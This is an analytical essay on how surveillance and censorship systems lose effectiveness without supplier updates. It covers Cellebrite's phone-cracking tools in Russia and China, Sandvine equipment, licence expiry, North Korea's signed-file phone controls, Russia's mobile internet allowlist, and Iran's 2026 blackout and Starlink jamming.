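Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells the Universal Forensic Extraction Device, or UFED. Police connect a seized phone to it, and the tool tries to get past the lock by exploiting flaws in the phone's software or chips that the manufacturer has not fixed. If this works, it copies messages, photographs, contacts and call records. In 2020 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles many political prosecutions, said that law enforcement agencies had used Cellebrite's tools on phones 26,000 times in the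 previous year, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. After reports that the committee was using the tools against the opposition, Cellebrite (2021) announced on 18 March that it would immediately stop selling products and services in Russia and Belarus.

### An iPhone opened three months later

On 31 May 2021 Russian security officers took the activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg. Four days earlier he had dissolved Open Russia, the opposition group he led, to protect its staff from prosecution. Investigators confiscated his iPhone 12 and MacBook, and he did not give them his passwords. In July 2022 he received a four-year prison sentence, and Russia released him in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

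*Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite*, published in June 2026 by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that Pivovarov's iPhone had recorded a USB connection on 17 June 2021 to a machine whose identifier the lab had previously traced to Cellebrite. Pivovarov also had a copy of the interior ministry's forensic report from his prosecution, which names two Cellebrite products. The ministry's experts had collected data from WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber, and searched for the names of opposition figures. The phone's record and the ministry's report leave little doubt that the tool still worked three months after the cut-off.

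The same experts failed to open the MacBook. They blamed its encryption, and the researchers found what appear to be the experts' failed login attempts. This failure is probably weak evidence about ageing, because there is no sign that the experts could have opened an encrypted MacBook before March 2021 either.

Citizen Lab concluded that much of Cellebrite's UFED has kept working long after updates stopped, and noted that it has had an offline mode. Gee (2026), Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, disagreed in *Response Requested*, an email to the researchers, writing that machines sold before March 2021 would now be incompatible with modern phones and that old forensic tools become ineffective "within a short period of time".

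Each side has a reason for its view. Citizen Lab wants Cellebrite to disable its machines remotely when customers abuse them, which would be pointless if the machines soon stopped working anyway. Cellebrite wants to show that leaving Russia was enough. But their claims mostly concern different dates. Citizen Lab's forensic evidence is from 2021, and Gee was describing what a machine from that time could do in 2026. Both can be right if the tool becomes less effective over a few years.

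### How phone makers make the tool obsolete

A UFED that no longer receives updates can still open the phones it was built to open, but it becomes obsolete as people replace those phones or install software that fixes the flaws it relies on.

Leaked lists of what Cellebrite could open in April 2024 show both processes. It could open the iPhone 12, 13 and 14 if they ran version 17.0.3 or earlier of Apple's operating system, iOS, according to AppleInsider's *Cellebrite can't crack iPhones running iOS 17.4 or later*. Access to versions 17.1 to 17.3.1 was listed as "coming soon". Apple had released iOS 17.1 the previous October, so phones updated to it had stayed out of reach for more than five months while Cellebrite's engineers worked on the problem, and a tool that no longer received updates would presumably never have caught up.

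9to5Mac's *Cellebrite can’t unlock many iPhones* (2024) explains that Cellebrite could unlock the iPhone XR and iPhone 11 for longer, on versions up to iOS 17.3.1, because of flaws in their hardware. Apple can't repair a chip with a software update, so such a flaw lasts until the owner buys another phone. The flaw doesn't guarantee access, however, since Cellebrite could not yet unlock even these models on iOS 17.4.

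Cheaper Android phones often stop receiving software updates after a few years. *How the Military Exposed the Tools That Let Authorities Break Into Phones* (Petti, 2025) reports that a Marine Corps contracting document describes Cellebrite's access to many of these phones. The document's list of capabilities appears to date from December 2023, and William Budington of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it just a snapshot. He said that data can no longer be extracted from a phone if its owner has updated it fairly recently.

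New hardware can also remove whole classes of flaw. Apple's latest chips attach a secret 4-bit tag to each piece of memory a program uses, and stop the program at once if it presents the wrong tag. There are at most 16 tags, so an attacker who guesses will usually crash the program before taking control of it. Elcomsoft, one of the suppliers Russian police now depend on, calls this a hard roadblock in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*. Yet Cellebrite (2026) announced support for the iPhone 17, which has one of these chips, about six months after Apple released it. Support can mean anything from copying an unlocked phone to breaking into a locked one, but either way it took continuing engineering work.

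Apple and Google, two of the world's richest companies, make these tools obsolete by fixing security flaws, with almost no help from dissidents. They do this to protect customers everywhere, including from thieves, so people in Russia get the fixes whether or not there is any unrest. Citizens therefore don't need laboratories or budgets of their own. Opponents of a regime can occasionally speed up the fixes. In 2025 Amnesty International's technical staff found that Cellebrite's tools had exploited three previously unknown Android flaws on a Serbian activist's phone, and Google has since patched them.

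### What a three-month gap can show

An invented example gives an idea of the pace. Suppose that a police force's tool gets its last update today, and that each year a quarter of the phones still within its reach pass out of reach because their owners update or replace them. After t years, the share left is:

share(t) = 0.75^t

A tool that keeps 75 per cent of its reach each year has 42 per cent left after three years, and its half-life is about 2.4 years. The table compares this with a tool whose reach halves every 2.2 months, the rate at which Excalibur shells lost accuracy in Ukraine.

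| Time since last update | Quarter lost each year | Half-life of 2.2 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 93% | 39% |
| 1 year | 75% | 2% |
| 3 years | 42% | almost none |
| 5 years | 24% | almost none |

The success with Pivovarov's phone is consistent with both slow and fast decay. If the tool could have opened his phone in March, it had a 93 per cent chance of still opening it in June under slow decay and a 39 per cent chance under fast decay. The success is therefore only weak evidence for slow decay, favouring it by a little over two to one. Apple had launched the iPhone 12 in October 2020, five months before the cut-off, so Cellebrite had had time to prepare for that model.

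A success after a year would be much more informative, because the two chances would then be 75 and 2 per cent. There are reports of use about that long after the cut-off. In *Russia still using Israeli tech to hack detainees' cellphones*, Yaron (2022) found Investigative Committee documents that pointed to continuing use, but some were training materials, which can still mention a tool that no longer opens many phones. The case of the anti-war activist Dmitry Ivanov is stronger evidence. Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026) reports that Russia's security service, the FSB, extracted data from his phone with Cellebrite technology after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and therefore at least eleven months after the cut-off.

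Both cases are weaker evidence than Pivovarov's. UFED can also copy a phone whose owner has given up the passcode, so using it does not prove that it broke a lock. Access Now also cites a 2024 investigation by First Department, a Russian human rights group, which suggests that Russian officials may have obtained software updates years after Cellebrite left. If they did, the cut-off was incomplete, and the later cases are not evidence of how long an old version keeps working.

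In 2025 sources told the business publication RBC that Russian police were short of equipment for breaking into phones, and that the shortage had grown worse since the invasion. Cellebrite, Sweden's MSAB and Canada's Magnet had all left the market, according to Meduza's *Russian law enforcement reportedly struggling with a shortage of smartphone hacking equipment* (2025). Police had turned to Chinese and Russian products, though Cellebrite's UFED was still in use at border crossings. The Insider's *Russia’s state security forces face shortage of smartphone hacking equipment* adds that the shortage had delayed investigations and left more cases unsolved, especially where a phone was the main evidence.

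Four years after the cut-off, the tool was still somewhat useful, but not useful enough for the investigators. This roughly matches the slow column's prediction, but sanctions reduced the supply of machines while phones became harder to open, and the reports do not separate the two effects. At a forensics conference in Moscow in September 2025, Olga Tushkanova, an Investigative Committee official, wondered aloud what she would buy if Cellebrite came back. She indicated that her staff could not buy its products, which makes a steady official supply of updates unlikely but does not rule out black-market purchases.

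The same conference showed what police do when the software fails. The committee's new guidelines let forensic experts ask investigators to obtain a password, or to bring in the phone's owner for "biometric identification", according to Meduza's *What a top Russian cyber forensics conference reveals*. Holding a phone up to its owner's face requires no engineering. Guessing the password is much less promising. One speaker estimated that an eight-character password on a modern Android phone would take about 10,000 years to crack.

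When the tool can open fewer phones, the effect on the police depends on whose phones they want. If they would accept opening an eighth as many phones as before, the tool in the invented example would stay useful for about seven years, according to the formula for useful life. But an activist who expects to be arrested has good reason to install every update and turn the phone off before a search. The tool will therefore probably stop working first on the phones that interest a regime most, and the average share of phones it can open will overstate what the police can still find.

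A country that loses its Cellebrite contract loses some capability the same day, even if its old machines still work. Customers can send phones they can't open to the company's own laboratories, which use more advanced methods, and that service ends with the contract.

### Resellers and copies

In October 2020, five months before it left Russia, Cellebrite (2020) announced that it would stop selling in China and Hong Kong. Hong Kong police had seized thousands of phones during the 2019 protests, and the activist Joshua Wong said the police had used Cellebrite's technology to open his phone.

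The ban did not stop brokers from offering the products. Citizen Lab cites reports that Hong Kong's authorities kept obtaining Cellebrite technology and updates through resellers. The Intercept's *Chinese Police Kept Buying Cellebrite Phone Crackers* (2021) found brokers still advertising the products in Hong Kong, but the purchases and updates it documents were on the Chinese mainland. A week after the announcement, a procurement notice recorded a purchase by police in Guangxi. In November, a reseller's engineer delivered the software to border guards in Tibet and showed them how to extract WeChat messages. The following April, a reseller won a contract to maintain and update a UFED belonging to police in Wenzhou.

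Cellebrite disputed this, saying that it had deactivated every unit in China and Hong Kong and had no record of later sales there (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Cellebrite responds to allegations*, 2021). One reseller, Beijing Information Security Technology, had attested that all the units it held had been destroyed, and Cellebrite said that it had never authorised the reseller that supplied the guards in Tibet. But in May 2021 the Beijing company was advising customers to keep their devices offline so that they would not become unusable, and promising to update them offline. This suggests that Cellebrite could deactivate connected devices, but that customers could easily prevent it by keeping them offline.

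Reselling works because the engineers who write the updates do not choose who receives them. As long as Cellebrite supplies thousands of other agencies, a regime needs only one broker with access to the current version. Refusing to maintain a product is a stronger sanction when the regime is its only user, because the regime cannot get updates through another customer.

Copying a supplier's tool is harder. In 2015 Cellebrite alleged in American court filings that Oxygen Software, a Russian company, had obtained an unauthorised UFED and worked out how it disabled the screen locks on Samsung and LG phones. Cellebrite did not pursue the case. A copy like this gives a regime another tool for the same phones, but someone still has to find new flaws when the phone makers fix the old ones. Chinese companies had plenty of engineers and a large home market, but according to a specialist on Chinese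 policing interviewed by The Intercept, Chinese academic writing in 2021 still presented UFED as a benchmark that domestic products could not match.

### Sandvine in Belarus and Pakistan

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold equipment that inspects internet traffic. During Belarus's disputed presidential election in August 2020, the government blocked websites and much of the internet was inaccessible for at least three days. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Sandvine's equipment was integral to the censorship, according to BloombergQuint's *Belarusian Officials Shut Down Internet With Technology Made by U.S. Firm*. Protesters soon found ways around the blocks.

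Sandvine ended its contract on 15 September, saying that someone had inserted "custom code" into its products to restrict the flow of information and that this breach had automatically terminated the licence. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belarus*, the state traffic exchange would get no more updates or technical help, but the equipment would remain usable in the short term. Ten days later, Sandvine (2020) again demanded that Belarus return the equipment.

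Much less is known about what happened to the equipment afterwards. Belarus shut down internet service again in 2021, according to a review from the Belarusian Association of Journalists, but there seems to be no public record of whether it used Sandvine's machines. A government can cut connections without inspecting any traffic, so the shutdown does not show whether the old filters still worked. Belarus in Focus reports that in April 2021 the authorities also proposed a law that would let a presidential agency suspend or limit telecommunications networks, which would give them another way to control the internet without a foreign supplier.

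The custom code is another reason Belarus is a poor test. If Sandvine was right, somebody working for the government could already modify the product. Losing the manufacturer's updates would then have left fewer engineers, and perhaps only worse ones, to work on the system, but they could still have changed it.

Sandvine ended its contract in Pakistan under pressure from American sanctions, and the Chinese company Geedge took over in 2023. Geedge built on Sandvine's hardware and improved the existing system's ability to track traffic and block circumvention tools, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes*. The machines that inspect traffic are expensive and have to sit inside internet providers' networks, so a new supplier saves much of the cost and delay if it can reuse them. Because Pakistan replaced Sandvine's engineers with Geedge's,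 its case doesn't show how long the old software would have lasted without them.

### Licences that expire

Everything so far assumes that a product keeps running when its supplier leaves. A supplier can prevent that by selling access for a limited period. The software checks a date or a code before it starts, and refuses to run once the licence has lapsed. Useful life is then whichever is shorter:

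useful life = min(T, L)

Here T is how long the system would otherwise have lasted, and L is the time left on the licence. A large spare margin and slow decay do not help the owner if L is a few weeks.

Cellebrite says that since March 2021 it has been able to stop a UFED from working when its licence expires, but only if the device is connected to the internet. In 2022 Yaron asked whether the company had remotely disabled the tools it had sold to Russia. Its lawyers replied that it had halted and blacklisted the licences, but did not say whether it had disabled the tools. Cellebrite also says that it is moving all customers to annual subscriptions, and that a device will stop working as soon as its subscription runs out. If a police force's annual licences expire on dates spread evenly over the year, a supplier that stops renewing them will disable half the machines within six months and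 all of them within twelve. Under the slow decay in the invented example, the same machines would still open three-quarters of the phones they could originally open after a year.

According to Global Voices, Geedge has also put a time limit on customers' access to its software, using a licensing program from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. Thales says that Geedge's products do not need the program to function. A government that buys from Geedge to escape Western suppliers may therefore give a Chinese company the power to switch off its firewall.

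A regime that sees this risk can insist on a permanent licence, or on the "long-term authorization" that Myanmar's junta obtained. It can also pay someone to remove the licence check, which may be difficult, especially if part of the software runs on the supplier's own servers. But if the software is no longer updated, this work has to be done only once, and one person's solution could then keep every copy in the country running.

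## Closed networks and shutdowns that need fewer updates

A regime that can no longer get updates may still keep an old system useful by blocking more broadly. Cutting off every connection that officials have not approved takes less skill than rewriting a firewall's rules for recognising VPNs, and it also stops tools invented after the engineers left. However, the regime loses trade and services as a result.

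### Blocking everything unfamiliar

A blocklist blocks only what officials have listed, while an allowlist blocks everything they haven't listed. Suppose that each year developers release 20 new ways around a filter, and businesses and public bodies launch 1,000 new online services. After two years without updates, a blocklist will be less effective because it lets through all 40 new evasion methods along with the 2,000 new services. An allowlist will still block the evasion methods, but it will do more harm to the economy and public services because it also blocks all 2,000 new services.

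An allowlist replaces much of a blocklist's engineering work with clerical work, because officials can correct most of its mistakes without engineers. When a hospital complains that patients can't open its booking site, a clerk adds the site to the list. A blocklist's mistakes are harder to find, because people who get around it with a VPN have no reason to report that the VPN works.

A complete shutdown needs even less updating, though it can still fail. In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered operators to cut off internet access and, for a day, mobile calls. This took almost no special software, but staff at the operators had to obey. The internet came back after five days, and Mubarak resigned nine days later. The OECD put the direct cost of the shutdown at about $90 million. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that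 the shutdown helped spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out and gathered in their neighbourhoods.

### North Korea's phones

North Korea has taken coarse control furthest. Its phones connect to a closed national network that carries only state-approved sites, so a VPN could not reach a foreign server. People can still bring in foreign films and apps on memory cards or pass them from phone to phone. In *Project Reveal*, Williams and Schiess examined North Korean devices and software to learn how the state tries to prevent this.

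When someone transfers a file to a phone, the phone first checks its type. It accepts common formats for video, sound, pictures and documents, as well as Android apps. It then looks for a valid digital signature, a code that software computes from a file with a secret key and that other software can check. The phone accepts two signatures:

- **NATISIGN**, which the government adds to official apps and media.
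- **SELFSIGN**, which the phone adds to files its owner creates, such as photographs. It contains the phone's identity number, so the file will open only on that phone and any others named in the signature.

If the file is of the wrong type or has neither signature, the phone deletes it, so the software can remove a South Korean drama without recognising it. The censors need no new rule for a drama that came out last week, because it also lacks a signature.

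The core of this system seems to have gone years without an update. Williams and Schiess analysed two Windows programs that add SELFSIGN signatures to files for approved purposes. One displayed an expiry date of September 2014 and the other December 2015, but devices from 2014 to 2019 still accepted their signatures. Williams and Schiess took this as a sign that the state had never changed the signing keys or the system's inner workings.

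Old keys are also a weakness. Each program contains the key it signs with and needs only the target phone's identity number, so anyone with a leaked copy could approve a foreign film for a friend's phone. A copy from 2013 would still have worked on a phone from 2019. Either few copies leaked, or the state thought replacing the keys on every phone was not worth the effort.

### Years between changes

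North Korean engineers did change other parts of the phones, usually after people had found a way around the controls.

| Date | Change | Apparent reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–14 | The state introduces signature checks and pushes owners to upgrade | People were watching foreign media on their phones |
| After August 2014 | Wi-Fi stops working on smartphones | People were using an embassy's open hotspot |
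| 2018 | Wi-Fi returns in part of Pyongyang, under tight control | Scientists needed faster access to research |
| 2019 | A new phone, the Pyongyang 2425, blocks access to its memory over USB | People were using USB to install hacking software |

With its new Wi-Fi network, Mirae, the state restored a useful service without giving up control. Users need an approved device, a special SIM card and a password. Engineers fixed the network's details in an app and removed the menu for finding other networks. At an unknown date, they also moved signature checks from individual apps to a deeper level of the operating system, because people had been opening forbidden files in the web browser.

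A plausible inference is that USB was closed to stop users from taking control of their phones. Two North Korean escapees told Williams and Schiess that they used to connect a phone to a laptop and install a Chinese program that gave them full control of the phone. One said the method worked on models up to one first sold in 2017, but not on later ones. A law that took effect in late 2020 also made it a crime to install a "phone manipulation program".

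The four changes came a little over two years apart on average, counting from 2012. A firewall with monthly updates, like those Geedge offered Myanmar, would have had 84 updates over the same seven years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because outsiders see only the changes that appear on a few smuggled devices, and some of Geedge's updates were probably minor. But even with five unseen changes for each visible one, North Korea would have made a change about every three and a half months.

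The updates may also have mattered little to most users. One of the escapees guessed that fewer than 10 per cent of people had tried to take over their phones, and the other estimated about 30 per cent of the university students he knew. Both men had technical training, so their acquaintances were probably unusual, and some of the people who tried only wanted a different start-up screen or a better resale price. If the state had left the USB connection open, the signature checks would presumably have kept working for most people for some time. However, a few hackers already sold the service to people who could not do it themselves, so more people could have come to exploit the weakness.

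New phones make it harder to do without engineers. North Korean companies adapt Chinese models, and engineers have to build the controls into each new model and version of Android. A state that dismissed these engineers could still control its existing phones, but as those wore out it would have to either go without replacements or import phones with weaker controls.

More recent evidence shows that North Korean engineers are still changing the phones' software. Daily NK, a news organisation in Seoul, smuggled out a phone in late 2024, and the BBC demonstrated it the following year. When the user typed the Korean for "South Korea", the phone replaced it with "puppet state". It changed *oppa*, a word that young South Korean women use for a boyfriend, to "comrade", and displayed a warning. It also took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it where the user could not open it. Earlier phones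 already took screenshots, but correcting people's language goes well beyond checking files. These additions extend the state's control, but they do not show that the old signature checks had stopped working.

North Korea also uses many people to supplement its software. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) cites estimates that as many as one person in 20 is part of the surveillance system. Security agents stop people in the street and search their phones, and neighbourhood leaders notice when a household has more visitors than usual. Near the Chinese border, some people use smuggled Chinese phones, which don't have the state's software and are likely to be found only in a search. As with riot police, the equipment may seem durable partly because people make up for its failures. But those people can take bribes, which the paper suggests is one reason the state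 is installing cameras to watch its own security forces.

### Russia's allowlist

Russia is trying to add an allowlist to an internet that was built to be open. Widespread mobile internet shutdowns began in spring and early summer 2025, and the government said they were a defence against Ukrainian drones. That September it introduced a list of services that would stay online during the shutdowns. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* describes this as a shift from blocking particular traffic to blocking everything except approved traffic.

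The restrictions soon became routine. They affected more than 60 per cent of mobile internet sessions in the first half of 2026, most often by limiting people to the allowlist, according to CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026). Kommersant's *Бань-ка по белому* (2026) reports that only 30 per cent of sessions in the district around Moscow were unrestricted in July. When African leaders met in Moscow that October, the authorities limited mobile users in the city centre to the allowlist for three days, according to Vesti.az's *В Москве ограничили работу мобильного интернета* (2026).

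Keeping the list up to date takes a lot of clerical work. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that it covered more than 900 services by November 2026, so officials had added more than 60 a month on average. They had to think of needs that are easy to overlook. Громова's *«Белый список» сайтов и приложений в России* lists more than 20 entries for apps that monitor blood glucose. Москва 24's *Сервисы Минсельхоза России включили в "белый список"* (2026) reports that the agriculture ministry's services were added only in August 2026, so that farmers could keep registering machinery and processing documents for grain and land.

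In early August 2026, eleven months after the list began, it still lacked Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and several other large banks. CNews also found that the sites people could open varied between operators, and put the number at only a few dozen. That looks low compared with the ministry's list, but operators may not have opened every site the ministry had approved.

Some of the upkeep does need engineers. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November that the list had almost reached the limit operators' networks could handle. Removing old entries to make room is clerical work, but raising the limit would probably mean changing the equipment or its software.

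The list also let through traffic that officials had not approved. Many websites share an IP address, so approving one site's address can also open the other sites that use it. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses, a plan that the FSB had endorsed. Another way around the list needs no technical skill. A source quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) said that a site could register as an online shop, pass the checks and then start offering a VPN.

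Some VPN tools also get past filters that read only a website's name, by putting the name of an approved site in the first message of a connection. A filter that also checks the address is harder to get past, because the developer then needs a server on an approved network. An allowlist leaves far fewer places to hide such a server than the open internet does, and an official who finds one can remove its address from the list. But the regime first needs engineers at the operators and hosting companies to set up the address checks properly.

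Russia's allowlist has a much larger gap, which the government left on purpose. It applies only to mobile networks, so people can still use the ordinary filtered internet, and VPNs, at home or wherever they find Wi-Fi. The gap matters much less during a protest, when most people in the street have only a mobile connection. The allowlist may therefore suit a regime that wants to stop crowds from coordinating or sending out video, but it does little to stop people from reading foreign news at home.

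### What coarse control costs

Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 deliberate shutdowns and restrictions cost the world economy $19.7 billion that year. Russia accounted for $11.9 billion of this, or about half a per cent of what its economy produces in a year. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, used a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks. We Are Tech Africa's *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025* explains that the method combines the size of the digital economy, the length of the disruption and the number of users affected. In simplified form:

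loss = daily value of the digital economy × days × share of users affected

If a country's digital economy is worth $100 million a day and the government cuts off a quarter of users for ten days, the estimated loss is $250 million.

These figures are rough, and some of the errors push them upwards. The method treats a ban on a social media platform as affecting every internet user, including those who never use the platform. A calculation of this kind also counts a sale as lost even if the customer buys the item a week later. But it leaves out slower damage, such as investment that goes to another country. About $3.7 billion of the Russian figure comes from a measure that let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many Western web pages load. Top10VPN counted this as an outage, though it was not a mobile shutdown. The allowlist was only a few months old at the end of 2025, so we can infer little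 from the estimate about what it cost in 2026.

More direct signs of damage appeared in 2026. Mobile data traffic fell in the first half of the year, by 40 per cent in some regions, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). Customers moved to cheaper tariffs or other operators. Shops whose card terminals rely on mobile data have had to ask for cash during shutdowns, and online shops that are not on the list lose mobile customers to large marketplaces that are. Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reports that state bodies bought three times as many landline telephones in the first eight months of the year.

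But precise filtering also does damage, so not all of this harm is additional harm from coarse control. On 3 April 2026 apps and services failed at five large Russian banks, and turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped accepting bank cards, so staff let passengers through free. A technical director at the consultancy RTM Group blamed Russia's VPN blocking, according to Re: Russia. Roskomnadzor reportedly told the media to remove reports making this connection. If the director was right, a regime that stopped trying to recognise VPNs would at least avoid such accidents.

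Cost limits how long a regime can keep coarse control in place, even if the control never becomes less effective. If a regime will accept a total loss of B in a year, and the measure costs c a day, then:

days of use per year = B / c

If a complete blackout cost 5 per cent of each day's output, a regime willing to lose 1 per cent of its annual output could impose one for 73 days a year. If an allowlist that kept banks and shops open cut the loss to 1 per cent, the regime could use it every day. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Russia has put so much work into its list, since each useful service that officials add makes the restrictions easier to sustain.

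A regime can also reduce the cost by cutting off only people it doesn't depend on. Top10VPN found that shutdowns in Myanmar and Equatorial Guinea lasted all year. Myanmar's junta has cut connections in areas where the resistance is strong, and Equatorial Guinea's government cut off Annobón, a small, remote island where people had protested. Myanmar's restrictions cost an estimated $1.9 billion, between 2 and 3 per cent of the country's output and a much larger share than in Russia. The junta kept them anyway, so a regime fighting for survival may accept losses that would deter others. National blackouts, such as Iran's in January 2026, are harder to sustain because they also hurt the regime's supporters and reduce its own revenue.

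Some of the economic cost of internet restrictions falls over time. Top10VPN stops counting the cost of a social media ban after a year, assuming that people will have moved to other platforms. North Korea's rulers never let an open internet develop, so companies there have no foreign online customers to lose. Isolation has still reduced the country's economic growth, but no shop or bank there can identify a specific loss.

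Russia would find it much harder to reach that position, because its businesses and government developed with an open network. Even the present restrictions have annoyed people who took little interest in politics. Activists planned demonstrations against internet blocking in at least 28 cities for 29 March 2026, although only several dozen people, mostly teenagers, gathered on Bolotnaya Square in Moscow, where police detained 17. Extending the allowlist to home and office connections would remove most of the need to recognise VPNs, and so much of the need for updates. It would also cut off every foreign supplier, software service and research database that officials had not approved. Re: Russia judged in April 2026 that a fully allowlisted Russian internet was still some way off.

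## When foreign states help dissidents or attack the system

Shutdowns and allowlists work only on networks that a regime controls, and a foreign government or company may be able to offer people another connection. Outsiders may also have a laboratory and a budget. This matters for the first premise of the hypothesis, that systems used against citizens lose effectiveness slowly because citizens have neither. In Iran in January 2026, American engineers apparently helped protesters stay online despite the government's jamming. Seven weeks later, Israel used Tehran's traffic cameras to help it kill Iran's supreme leader.

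### The blackout of January 2026

Protests in Iran over inflation and a collapsing currency began on 28 December 2025 and soon became a movement against the political system. They reached all 31 provinces, according to Mai Sato's *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report for the UN Human Rights Council. At first the authorities slowed or cut internet connections only in certain districts. On 8 January they cut off the whole country, and international traffic fell to almost nothing in just over two hours.

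Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, found that no circumvention tool relying on ordinary connections could work. The authorities initially disabled even the national network that normally keeps domestic services running. Text messages stopped, and calls went through for only a few hours a day. Many trusted insiders lost the unrestricted SIM cards the state had given them, according to Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026). Estimates of the shutdown's length range from ten days to about three weeks, because connections came back in stages and most foreign sites stayed blocked.

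The shutdown was technically simple. Most of Iran's international traffic passes through a gateway run by a state company, which set its equipment to discard the data. In 2019 the company had also withdrawn many of the routes that foreign networks use to find Iranian ones. In 2026 it left more than 80 per cent of these routes in place, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). A system that no longer received updates could probably have done the same.

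The killing peaked on 8 and 9 January, when security forces shot thousands of protesters and bystanders, according to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026). Sato received evidence of machine guns mounted on vehicles and of shots fired into unarmed crowds from rooftops. The government put the death toll at 3,117. By mid-February, a rights group had confirmed 7,015 deaths and was still reviewing 11,744 more. The large protests had mostly ended by mid-January.

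Some Iranians stayed online through Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. Activists had been smuggling its terminals into Iran since 2022, helped by an American exemption to sanctions, and about 50,000 were in the country by January, according to *You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026). WBHM's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* quotes an estimate that about half of them were in use. Iran has roughly 90 million people, so there was about one terminal in use for every 3,600.

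SpaceX stopped charging Iranian users that month. The American government also covertly sent in about 6,000 more terminals, the first it had sent directly, according to The New Arab's *US smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals to Iran* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That shipment increased the number of terminals in Iran by about 12 per cent, so activists had brought in most of them before any government sent equipment.

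### Jamming, and where the 10 per cent figure comes from

A Starlink terminal communicates by aiming a narrow beam at satellites that cross the sky within minutes. To aim the beam, it needs its own position, which it usually gets from GPS. Iran appears to have jammed Starlink's frequencies with noise and broadcast false GPS signals that gave terminals the wrong position. Terminals then lost some of the data they sent and received.

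Many news reports said that packet loss in Tehran fell from about 35 to 10 per cent after Starlink's engineers intervened. The figures come from a post on X by NasNet, an informal group that helps Iranians use Starlink. An article from that week, *Starlink tries to stay online in Iran as regime jams signals*, dates the post to Saturday 10 January. As translated in Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*, the post credited "cooperation with the Starlink technical team" and gave both numbers as approximate. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NasNet attributed the fall to a software update.

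The only evidence for the fall is therefore one post by a group that took part in the work and wants people to use Starlink. NasNet does not seem to have published its measurements, and SpaceX had not commented publicly by late January. Militarnyi's writer, who has worked with SpaceX against Russian jamming in Ukraine, finds the claim credible and suspects that the update let terminals work out their position from Starlink's signals instead of GPS.

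Other figures from the same month differ, mostly because they cover different places and times.

| Packet loss | Where and when | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 80% | Some areas, 8–10 January | Anonymous users, quoted by the digital rights specialist Amir Rashidi |
| 35%, then 10% | Tehran, by 10 January | NasNet's post |
| 10–40% | Parts of Tehran, from 11 January | Filterwatch's research |
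| 20% | One terminal over 24 minutes in January | The terminal's own diagnostic data |

The diagnostic data are the most direct evidence, though they come from a single Starlink terminal. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* reports that the terminal was receiving 18 GPS satellites clearly but no longer treated them as reliable, which points to false signals.

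If NasNet's numbers are right and the jamming began with the blackout, the jammers lost effectiveness extremely fast:

half-life ≈ 2 days × ln 2 / ln(35 / 10) ≈ 1.1 days

None of the weapons in Ukraine declined as quickly. But the improvement ended when intense jamming resumed on the night of 11 January. Network specialists told Filterwatch that the jammers were probably portable or mounted on vehicles, and a driver can move one to another street without an engineer. NasNet also said that the regime was making its own updates. Each side seems to have responded to the other within a day or two, whereas a cycle in Ukraine's drone war takes at least two weeks.

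Even heavy packet loss did not silence a terminal, because internet software sends lost packets again. If each packet is lost with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed is:

attempts = 1 / (1 − p)

That gives 1.1 attempts at 10 per cent loss, 1.5 at 35 per cent and 5 at 80 per cent. Jamming tends to come in bursts, so the real delays would have been less regular. Repeated attempts only delay a text message but make a video call unusable, which fits what users reported. Even a small drop in the jamming's effectiveness would have kept it from blocking all communication.

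### What the terminals changed

The terminals got evidence out of the country but did not save the protests. Raha Bahreini, an Iran researcher at Amnesty International, told Reuters that the organisation had verified dozens of videos, including footage of dead and injured protesters, and believed that almost all came from people with access to Starlink (via TechCentral). The Space Review's *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* similarly concludes that Starlink affected what people knew but did not determine the outcome.

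A shutdown is meant to stop people from organising and to keep the outside world from seeing what happens to them. A video has to leave the country just once, so the shutdown could hide events only if almost no terminals worked, and a few thousand were probably enough to defeat it. The shutdown still worked well against crowds, because one terminal for every 1,800 people can do little to help them coordinate. Some people turned to apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. Aceto and colleagues count more than 72,000 downloads of one such app in three days, but nobody had checked whether it was secure.

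The authorities also used drones to find terminals, confiscated them, and warned the public that owning one was a crime. In November 2025, Iran had told a board of the UN's telecommunications agency that it was struggling to locate and disable them.

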